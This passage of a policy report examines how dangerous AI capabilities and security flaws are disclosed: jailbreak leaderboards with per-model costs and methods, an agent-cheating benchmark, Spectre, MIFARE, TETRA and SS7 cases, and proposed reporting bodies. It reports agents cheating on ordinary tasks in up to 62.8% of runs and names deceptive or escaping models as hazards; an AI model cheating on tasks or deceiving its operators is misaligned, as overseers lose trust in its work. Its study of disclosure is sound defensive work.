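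From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors, and it permits public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. But it covers only reports of breaches, and a developer can have a model with a dangerous capability without breaking any rule. California's law fits a capability finding better because an employee can invoke it without showing that the company broke a rule. Neither law gives independent researchers a right to publish.

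### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Confidentiality terms can change quickly when they attract public attention. The companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview, had signed agreements with such terms. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he understood the terms to prevent participants from telling other organisations about critical vulnerabilities they found (full letter in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He said a large hospital or utility, for example, should be able to warn smaller ones running similar software, though he accepted that somebody should vet the recipients. He also asked OpenAI to give participants in its own restricted cyber programme the same freedom, and said no contract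 should keep such information from the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies.

Anthropic described the terms differently. A spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they feared that attackers would single them out. Anthropic agreed that it had written the protections into the partners' contracts, so the two sides disagreed mainly about who had wanted the restriction.

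Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change that Anthropic announced on 18 May, but the dates make that doubtful. Quartz reported that he sent the letter that day, and Babu reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the looser terms a week earlier. Other critics had also objected, so outside pressure may still have played a part. The terms changed without anyone having to publish a vulnerability. The critics publicised the company's conduct, which they could do without helping an attacker.

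### Proposals for a reporting system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more permanent arrangement. Its many co-authors include specialists in software security, machine learning and law. They use "flaw" to cover safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security holes, and they make three proposals.

1. Finders would use a standard flaw report. It would record which version of the system they tested, what happened, which of the developer's policies the behaviour broke, how severe and how common the problem is, and whom it affects. Agreed rules of engagement would tell finders how to test responsibly. A developer could then reproduce a problem and rank it without a long correspondence.
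2. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope, borrowing from software bounties, and would give good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour.
3. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it affects. This matters because many jailbreaks transfer, meaning that a prompt written for one company's model also works on another's.

These measures would remove most of the excuses for ignoring a report, but they wouldn't force anyone to act on one. The coordination centre would probably add the most pressure, since a developer that did nothing would know its competitors had received the same warning.

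Barton-Cooper and Gleave address secrecy more directly. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and they could notify governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish the rubric they use to grade severity and, ideally, let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the case would count in published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year, and developers would routinely share jailbreak data with one another.

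Later, a clearinghouse outside the companies would take over much of this. It would grade each report, notify affected developers and governments together under a limited embargo, and then publish how often each model failed and how long the repair took. A coalition of university researchers has built an early part of this system, called FLARE-AI. The tool, released in July 2026, sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process.

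A common scale for severity is also on the way. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the scoring system for software flaws. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easily people can deploy it. The industry would still be setting its own standard, but a shared scale would make it harder for one developer to call trivial what another calls severe.

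### Publishing scores without the methods

Evaluators can publish statistics themselves, without waiting for a clearinghouse, by testing several models in the same way and releasing the scores while keeping the working attacks private. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 and explained the design in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyber. For each model, they estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the two low figures in the table.

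| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | About $58, or $24 for cyber alone |

A score published without its method has the same weakness as the announcements that software companies once dismissed as "theoretical", because readers have to trust the tester. But comparing companies makes the score harder to dismiss. Google can't easily argue that the attacks were unfair or unstoppable when two competitors withstood them. FAR.AI based its accompanying Minimal Standard, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand, entirely on defences that other developers already use. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah objected that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity.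 A single dollar figure indeed doesn't show those differences.

Readers could also misread the costs, which cover only the search for a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, not the price of an attack or the damage it would do. An expert would do better than the toolkit, since expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The ranking also shows attackers which model to try first, but the harm is probably small because FAR.AI found some of the building blocks on public sites that a person could locate in about fifteen minutes.

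Gray Swan, a security company, opened a much larger record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and collects many of its attacks through public competitions, which have paid out over $1 million in prizes. For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. On the chemical test, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

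Those percentages are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through GPT-6.2 Astra within 50 tries, and about a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. These are only rough estimates, because real attempts aren't independent and a developer may notice the attacker and close the account. Still, they suggest that the difference between a good score and a poor one is mostly how many times an attacker has to try.

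The tracker also covers how agents behave when no one is attacking them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks, in which Gray Swan ran each variant of 25 scenarios five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Publishing scores like these carries little risk, because they describe the model's conduct without revealing a technique for misusing it.

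Any public score gives developers a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which for safeguards is to make models refuse too many requests. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this by testing whether models still answer harmless requests.

The testers aren't fully independent either. FAR.AI has tested models for OpenAI before release, and OpenAI's model was one of the two that held up. Gray Swan sells evaluations to the kind of developer it ranks, and its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings they can cite in their own safety documents. These connections don't show that the scores are wrong, but outsiders have few ways to check them because the methods are private.

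These rankings are too new to show whether embarrassment pushes AI developers to fix problems, as publication pushed software vendors. They are most likely to work for safeguards, where a poor score means that a competitor already runs better defences. But ranking models by how much they could help a weapons maker once their safeguards had failed would direct attackers to the most useful model, and its developer could respond only by restricting who may use it.

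## Hardware, protocol and card flaws disclosed without a patch

Security researchers have dealt before with flaws that no patch could remove. These usually affect chips, radios and telephone networks, where the mistake is part of the design and people already own millions of copies. In the four cases below, a full repair was years away when the flaws became known. The outcomes differed widely, partly because governments became involved at different points.

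### Spectre and Meltdown

When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from memory, a modern processor saves time by predicting the outcome and continuing. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work leaves traces an attacker can read.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. The attacker makes many valid requests, until the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then requests a position outside the list. While the check waits for data, the processor reads a secret byte from that position and uses it to choose which entry of a second list to fetch. The processor then detects the error and discards the result, but the fetched entry stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times how long each entry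 takes to load and infers the secret byte from the fastest one. By repeating this, the attacker can read passwords and encryption keys. Meltdown, a related flaw, let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system.

The flaw comes from the way processors work ahead, not from a single line of code. Billions of devices have processors that do this, and it accounts for much of their speed. Kocher and colleagues thought makeshift countermeasures were possible for some processors, but that a sound solution required redesigning the chips.

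Project Zero told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. Kocher and colleagues had found Spectre independently and reported it to Intel, AMD, Arm, Qualcomm and several large software companies. Intel (2018) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter that Project Zero had extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 9 January 2018, after consulting the companies working on countermeasures. A core group had developed these, and Intel had then given selected computer makers and cloud providers what they needed to test and install them.

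The flaws became public on 3 January, six days earlier than planned and about seven months after they were first reported. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that information had been appearing in public since November. In Manion's experience, a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size.

US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public disclosure. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. Some Chinese companies already knew by then. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* names Alibaba and Lenovo, and reports that the Senate committee confirmed a third, Huawei. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) reports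 that the committee's chairman, John Thune, said only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the disclosure. Arm's witness said Arm had also contacted the government before then, but only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Arm had told some of those manufacturers within ten days of learning about the flaws.

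Intel told Congress it had kept the group small because telling critical infrastructure operators earlier would have made a leak more likely without producing countermeasures any faster. Earlier notice may not have sped up writing the countermeasures, but operators also have to test them. Manion warned that operators of industrial control systems and other safety-critical systems should not install the updates without significant testing, and advance notice would have given them time to plan that testing.

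Vendors also said they had to treat governments fairly. Governments are customers as well as regulators, and a company that tells one has to decide whether to tell the others. Microsoft ran a programme that warned qualifying governments, but only five days before planned publication. The flaws became public six days early, so that warning would have come too late. Manion thought the vendors could have reduced the surprise by telling the US government sooner, and knew of no leak the federal response teams had ever caused. The vendors seem to have accepted the criticism. Thune said several companies told the government about further variants more than a month before publication.

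The countermeasures were changes to operating systems and to microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Manion considered the whole process reasonably successful, but some updates caused new problems. Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer.

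The updates also slowed computers down, because clearing the traces takes time. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured the slowdown on several generations of processors. For tasks that rely heavily on the Linux operating system, it fell from over 30% on older chips to under 3% on newer ones, which no longer needed some of the slowest countermeasures. For web programs running in the Firefox browser, it stayed at about 20%, because the newest chips were still vulnerable to the attacks that made those countermeasures necessary.

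New hardware therefore dealt with only part of the problem. Randal (2023) judged in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that flaws like Meltdown had proved manageable, while those like Spectre had been much harder to counter. Randal also concluded that the commonly used countermeasures together protect against only a small subset of the variants.

Researchers were still finding new Spectre attacks in 2026. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes one that exploits the short gap between when a processor clears its predictions and when it next uses them. With the attack, an ordinary user's program could read protected memory with about 92% accuracy, even with all current defences against that type of Spectre attack switched on. The researchers told AMD and Intel in February. AMD said it would release a patch, but Intel didn't think the attack warranted one. In September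 another group published an attack that affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*.

### MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card chip made by the Dutch company NXP. In 2008, transport systems and office buildings around the world relied on it. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen broke its security and demonstrated the attack by riding the London Underground for free and getting into a building.

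NXP could not patch its cards because the weak cipher was built into the chip. About a billion cards had been distributed worldwide, including 2 million passes to Dutch buildings, according to *RFID-hack hits 1B digital access cards worldwide* (2008).

Radboud University (2008) says it immediately informed both the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, in confidence. In March the interior minister, Guusje ter Horst, warned parliament about the cards and said government institutions would take additional security measures. The researchers held back the details so that NXP and its customers could prepare. They sent NXP their article in June and planned to publish it in October.

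The public therefore knew of the danger about seven months before the method was due to appear. This was better than complete silence, because a building manager can post a guard at the door knowing only that the passes can be copied, while a forger needs to know how to copy them.

In July NXP asked a court to stop publication. Its director, Fred Rausch, said the company had wanted to prevent large-scale copying of the chip and hadn't had time for extra security measures (DutchNews, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008). The court refused on 18 July, ruling that freedom of speech outweighed NXP's commercial interests and that publishing scientific studies is very important in a democratic society (SecureIDNews, *Dutch court denies NXP injunction*, 2008). The court also attributed any damage to the production and sale of a flawed chip, not to the article.

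According to Out-Law, NXP complained after the ruling that some customers would need years rather than months to adapt their systems. That was probably true, but keeping the flaw secret for years would have worked only if nobody else broke a chip that anyone could buy, and every new card sold in the meantime would have added to the problem.

When the minister wrote to parliament, the ministry had not yet notified other countries, although most of the affected cards were abroad. Radboud had told a government that could protect its own buildings quickly but had no established duty to warn other governments.

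### TETRA:BURST

TETRA is a radio standard that the European standards body ETSI introduced in 1995. Police forces, armed services and operators of critical infrastructure use it in more than 100 countries. ETSI kept the encryption algorithms secret for nearly three decades, which prevented the independent research that usually finds flaws in open standards, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue obtained the algorithms and found a group of flaws it named TETRA:BURST.

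One algorithm, TEA1, was meant for commercial users and restricted exports, and its designers deliberately weakened it. An ETSI representative discussed the reasons in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. According to the Dutch-language magazine Computable, attackers could use the weakness to listen to private security services at ports, airports and railways, and to insert false data into the traffic that controls industrial equipment. The Dutch emergency services use a different algorithm that lacks this weakness, but other flaws affected their network. Midnight Blue says one of these would let criminals track radio users cheaply, which would give them early warning of a raid by special forces.

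Manufacturers could fix some of the flaws with software updates, but not the one in TEA1. That weakness is in the algorithm itself, so users have to switch to a different algorithm. One of the researchers told Computable that even where a patch existed, a network stayed vulnerable until every radio on it had the patch.

Midnight Blue first reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2021, according to NLnet (2023), a foundation that has funded the company's research. Midnight Blue also warned ETSI that year. The NCSC's guidelines allow six months for a coordinated disclosure, but this one took a year and a half. NLnet attributes the extra time to TETRA's critical uses, the complexity of the remedies, and the difficulty of tracking down the many vendors and users. Midnight Blue announced the flaws in July 2023 and scheduled the technical details for release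 on 9 August.

The delay let the NCSC circulate detailed advice privately before attackers could read it. A government centre was probably better placed to do this than a small company, since many of the users were police forces and armed services that don't advertise what equipment they have. But whoever weakened TEA1 knew about the weakness from the start, as did anyone they had told. Meanwhile, port and railway operators that the NCSC hadn't informed kept trusting their radios for another year and a half.

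Where no patch existed, operators could add other protections, such as end-to-end encryption. This scrambles a message in the sender's radio and unscrambles it only in the recipient's, so the weaker encryption between radio and mast matters less. ETSI also introduced three new algorithms to replace the old ones (Critical Communications Review, 2023).

Midnight Blue later obtained a popular version of the stopgap, end-to-end encryption that vendors typically supply only under strict confidentiality agreements, and found weaknesses in it too. The company thinks other versions probably have similar problems, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*. Operators had responded to the failure of one secret design by relying on another that few outsiders had examined. It would have been sensible to test the stopgap during the long embargo, before recommending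 it to police forces.

### SS7

Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, carries the messages that telephone networks use to connect calls, deliver texts and find subscribers who are travelling. Its designers assumed that only a few telephone companies would have access and that they would trust one another, so networks often act on a request without checking that the sender is entitled to make it.

An attacker who gains access can find a phone's location, listen to calls, and intercept or block text messages. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, that significant weaknesses had been known for more than a decade. They have been public since at least 2014. No patch can remove them, because the trust between networks is part of the standard. A carrier that refused every message it couldn't verify would cut its customers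 off from much of the world's telephone system, so carriers have to filter out suspicious requests and let the rest through.

The flaws were already public, so an embargo could not hide them, and there was no single vendor to report them to. Responsibility fell to regulators, and in the United States they relied mainly on advice. In 2018 a federal advisory committee published security practices for preventing intrusions and unauthorised location tracking. The Record's *FCC to probe ‘grave’ weaknesses in phone network infrastructure* reports that in 2024 the FCC asked carriers how they were preventing abuse of SS7 and of Diameter, a newer signalling protocol. Schneier's *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed* (2024) adds that the FCC asked them to list every attack since 2018, with the date, the technique and, if they knew it, the attacker's identity. The FCC evidently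 lacked a full record of the attacks.

David Simpson, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, said in May 2024 that nobody knew whether the voluntary approach was making any difference, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *FCC reviews comments on 'SS7' security implementation* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had commissioned a report on the subject in 2022, but it was still unpublished in February 2024, when Senator Ron Wyden was urging President Biden to release it. EPIC filed a freedom of information request for it.

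Publicity puts little pressure on the carriers because the work is split among hundreds of them and customers can't see which ones filter their traffic properly. Telling a government agency doesn't help much either if it only recommends improvements and doesn't check whether anyone has made them.

### Moving to something newer

| Case | Who heard first | Delay before the details came out | Temporary protection | Replacement |
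|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | Chip makers | About 7 months | Operating system and microcode updates | Redesigned processors |
| MIFARE Classic | Dutch government and NXP | About 7 months, with an early public warning | Extra security at buildings | Newer cards |
| TETRA:BURST | Dutch NCSC | About 20 months | Patches for some flaws, end-to-end encryption | New algorithms |
| SS7 | Flaws already public | None | Filtering by carriers | Newer signalling protocols |

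Chips, cards and radios stay in use for many years, so none of the embargoes could last until people had replaced the flawed equipment. The finders could only gain time for temporary protections, and finders of a dangerous AI capability with no fix are in the same position. These protections need as much testing as a patch would, since several of the Spectre and Meltdown updates and TETRA's end-to-end encryption had serious faults.

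The cases also support telling a government early, at least when it can act on the information. The Dutch government had buildings to guard in 2008, and its cyber security centre, the NCSC, had users of TETRA radios to find in 2022. In 2017 US-CERT could have helped hospitals and power companies prepare to test the Spectre and Meltdown updates. These cases don't bear out the usual objection that telling more people makes leaks more likely. Spectre and Meltdown became public early even though the vendors had told almost no governments, and a year and a half of coordination on TETRA through the NCSC ended with an announcement on the researchers' own terms. Two cases can't prove that governments keep secrets well, particularly since far fewer researchers were studying TETRA than Intel's processors.

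In all four cases, the owners of the flawed equipment could eventually replace it with something newer, though recent processors remain open to some Spectre attacks and Diameter has weaknesses of its own. Still, a transport company could order different cards, set a date for switching off the old ones and know roughly how much work was left.

Replacing the flawed product with a newer one doesn't work for an AI capability, because the next generation of models will usually be better at the dangerous task. The flawed equipment in these cases also belonged to the potential victims, so a transport company could protect its gates by replacing its cards and readers. If a model can plan cyberattacks, a hospital can't protect itself by switching to another model, because attackers can keep using the first one. The hospital has to strengthen its own network instead, and a supplier of synthetic DNA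 has to screen its orders more carefully. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are closer to the older cases, since operators can move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect.

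## Who receives a finding: developers, coordinators and governments

Hospitals and DNA suppliers can prepare for a dangerous AI capability only if someone tells them about it. At the end of 2026, a finder in the United States can report to the developer, the testers at CAISI or the specialist agencies, each of which can deal with part of the problem. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that opened in July, takes reports from anyone, but only about software flaws. None of them is responsible for collecting capability findings of every kind and getting each one to the people who could reduce the harm.

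### The 2024 plan for a coordinator

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, who proposed an early-warning system in 2024, worked with co-authors to design that missing role in detail. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They called the process coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, because the same capability can often serve both attackers and defenders.

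1. A finder reports the evidence to the model's developer and to a coordinator, ideally an office inside the US government. The finder may be a company's own tester, a contractor, a government evaluator or an independent researcher.
2. The coordinator sorts the reports by hazard and urgency. Finders use a standard form, and the urgency scale resembles one that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, applies to software flaws. That scale produces a decision, such as "track" or "act", instead of a score.
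3. The coordinator sends a serious report to a standing working group for that hazard. A government agency leads each group, and companies and outside experts take part. The plan has separate groups for chemical, biological, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats, for manipulation and deception, and for models that escape human control.
4. The working group checks the finding and organises the response. If hundreds of people or more could die, the President and the National Security Council take over the coordination.
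5. The developer restricts access to the model, protects it against theft and helps defenders use it for their own work.

The plan gains time for defenders but doesn't produce a patch. It works only if attackers either don't yet know that the capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. Secrecy maintains the first condition and access control maintains the second, so a finding that leaks can still leave defenders some time if the model is well guarded.

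The coordinator's designers estimated that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They considered housing it in CISA, the Department of Energy, CAISI's predecessor or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. They wanted a single office to receive reports because finders often don't know whom to tell, and many agencies to respond because responding takes expertise in the particular hazard. If no agency was responsible for a hazard, the coordinator would lead the response until one was.

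### Two worked examples

In the plan's first scenario, a company is partway through training a model when its tests show that the model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the results alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems so that their owners can patch them. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

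The first half of this story is fairly close to what happened in 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. But a Chinese model that could also build complete attacks appeared after five months instead of a year, and by November maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A coordinator would have helped spread the warning, but it would have done less about the shortage of people to write and install patches, which was the bigger constraint.

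The second scenario involves a biological design tool, an AI system that designs proteins or viruses. Users can train it further on data about pathogens, and each new version produces a larger share of designs that would probably work. Some of the proteins it designs have the same dangerous function as a known pathogen but a different genetic sequence. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen for sequences similar to known threats, so they might fill an order for one of these designs without noticing the danger.

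Academic researchers discover the problem while testing the tool before its release. If the law requires developers to report, the researchers tell the company and the company tells the coordinator. If the law doesn't require this and the company doesn't report the problem, the researchers tell the coordinator themselves through a protected channel. The coordinator passes the report to the biological working group, which is led by the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services and tests the finding in a military laboratory.

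The group then works on defenses around the model. It asks the developer to limit access to users with institutional backing and a legitimate purpose. DNA suppliers develop screening that checks what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. The tool might attach a signed certificate to each design recording what the user requested, which suppliers could require before filling an order. Health agencies could use the same tool to speed up vaccine development.

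This is a better example of a finding with no fix than the first, because the flaw isn't in anybody's software. The response would also be much slower. The scenario assumes that many more people could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. In that time, the government has to confirm the finding in a laboratory and an industry has to invent a new kind of screening. The laboratory work is itself risky if it involves making one of the designs. A coordinator would probably have to warn the DNA suppliers before the laboratory confirmed the finding.

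### What has changed since 2024

The plan identified four gaps in the American system, the first of which was in evaluation. Experts interviewed for the plan thought existing tests missed some of the risks, and a test written for one company's model often didn't work on another's. There was also no agreement on which capabilities were dangerous enough to report.

The government has since begun to close this gap for computer security. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It required agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities within 60 days and authorized the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models cross the threshold. It also created a voluntary scheme for showing such models to the government before release. Because the benchmark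 is classified, an outside finder can't use it to judge whether a result is worth reporting. The order set up nothing similar for biology.

The second gap was in reporting, where finders had good reasons to stay silent. Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets. Testers could be prosecuted for receiving classified facts about weapons that a model had worked out, and they might have to commit an illegal act to confirm that a model can guide someone through it. Evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection. California now protects some employees, but little has changed for outside evaluators.

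The third gap was in coordination. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to the plan, this requirement was unlikely to last, since it rested on a power that the government had mostly used to survey defence manufacturers, and the bureau wasn't set up to share what it received. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the only federal reporting requirement of this kind.

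The last gap was in defence, where no agency was clearly responsible for newer hazards such as models that act on their own or deceive their operators. In October 2026 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence will lead it. Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which would have led the cyber group in the 2024 plan, has no visible part in it. The task force could become the missing coordinator, but the announcement did not commit it to receiving findings.

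### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 created a coordinator for cybersecurity findings. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse opened as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to the law firm Steptoe, twelve days after the deadline.

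Gold Eagle is mainly meant to handle the number of flaws that AI models now find. Many teams were scanning the same popular programs and sending duplicate reports to already overwhelmed volunteers. Gold Eagle is meant to spread the scanning across more software, check the reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws are urgent. Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, an online platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Cybersecurity Dive reports. VINCE then sends the checked reports to the software's makers.

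Accounts differ on who runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) as joint managers.

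Gold Eagle appears to be operating. At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool for screening AI-generated reports that CISA and the Treasury released in August. The programme's effect is less clear. It coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, although they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

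The clearinghouse also depends on companies' willingness to share information. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says it can succeed only if industry trusts it. That trust depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulators when they share information about cyber threats. Congress had renewed the Act only until the end of September 2026, and Wiley Rein's alert advised participants to look for protection in contracts if it lapsed. Industry also has rival programmes. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard leads Athena.

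None of these arrangements provides a way to report a capability finding. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software. The evaluator can send the flaw to Gold Eagle, which will have it checked and contact the maker. If the evaluator also reports that the model finds such flaws in nine out of ten hospital systems, at a cost of $50 each, Gold Eagle has no process for handling that more important fact. A report that a model can help design a biological virus is outside both Gold Eagle's remit and the 2015 law's protections.

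### The case for a threat fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) for a separate body, an AI Threat Fusion Center, to handle the gravest findings. She would have it start with biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and government already have ways of sharing information about them, but she writes that no such mechanisms exist for biological risks.

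Her central argument is that intelligence agencies and AI companies each hold half of the evidence. Agencies know which groups are trying to obtain a weapon and where those groups get stuck, but that information is classified. Companies can see what people ask their models and how well the models answer, but can't tell which requests match a real plot. For example, neither side alone would raise the alarm about a model that had become good at one obscure step in preparing a pathogen. Its developer may see a modest gain on a biology test, while an analyst may recognise the step that defeated a known group.

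The centre would have staff with security clearances and computers for testing models against secret information. Companies would send it capability findings, dangerous prompts and answers, and signs of suspicious use, but not identifiable user logs. The centre would return warnings, often with the most sensitive facts removed so that people without clearances could read them. It would also advise on whether publishing particular data would help an attacker.

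Hersman identifies a legal obstacle that the 2024 plan treats only briefly. Export control law restricts sharing information that could help someone build certain weapons. A company that passes on such a finding may face civil penalties or criminal liability, so telling nobody is safer for the company. Competition law raises a similar concern when rival developers share what they know. Hersman therefore wants legal safe harbours for companies that report in good faith, and a firewall to stop the government from using their reports for punitive regulation or law enforcement.

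The firewall between reporting and enforcement is the hardest part to design. Companies would report more if the information couldn't be used against them, but the government wants the information so that it can act. If a company reported that its released model could help a small group make a weapon, officials would need the power to restrict the model, and the company might well see that as punishment. A workable rule would probably have to protect the company from fines for what it reported while leaving the government free to deal with the danger.

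Her design also leaves out two groups. Independent researchers have no obvious way to take part, because the members are government agencies and the leading AI companies. DNA suppliers and hospitals would depend on the centre to declassify findings, and agencies that handle secrets tend to release them slowly. The centre is a good idea as a channel between developers and intelligence agencies, but it would replace only part of the 2024 coordinator.

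### Legal duties to report

United States federal law mostly doesn't require a finder to report a finding. The law firm Pillsbury explains that Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing. The firm notes, however, that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, and the European Union has its own reporting requirements.

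| Rule | Who has to report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice, incidents | Developers that signed the code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same |
| EU code of practice, model report | Developers that signed the code | Release of a model in the EU | Normally by the release | EU AI Office |
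| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Every duty in the table falls on developers. None of these laws requires an outside evaluator who discovers that a model can help make a nerve agent to tell anyone. California provides a way for members of the public to report a critical safety incident but doesn't require them to use it.

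Nearly all the reporting triggers are events that have already happened. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets the shortest deadline, two days, for disrupted infrastructure. California's definition covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

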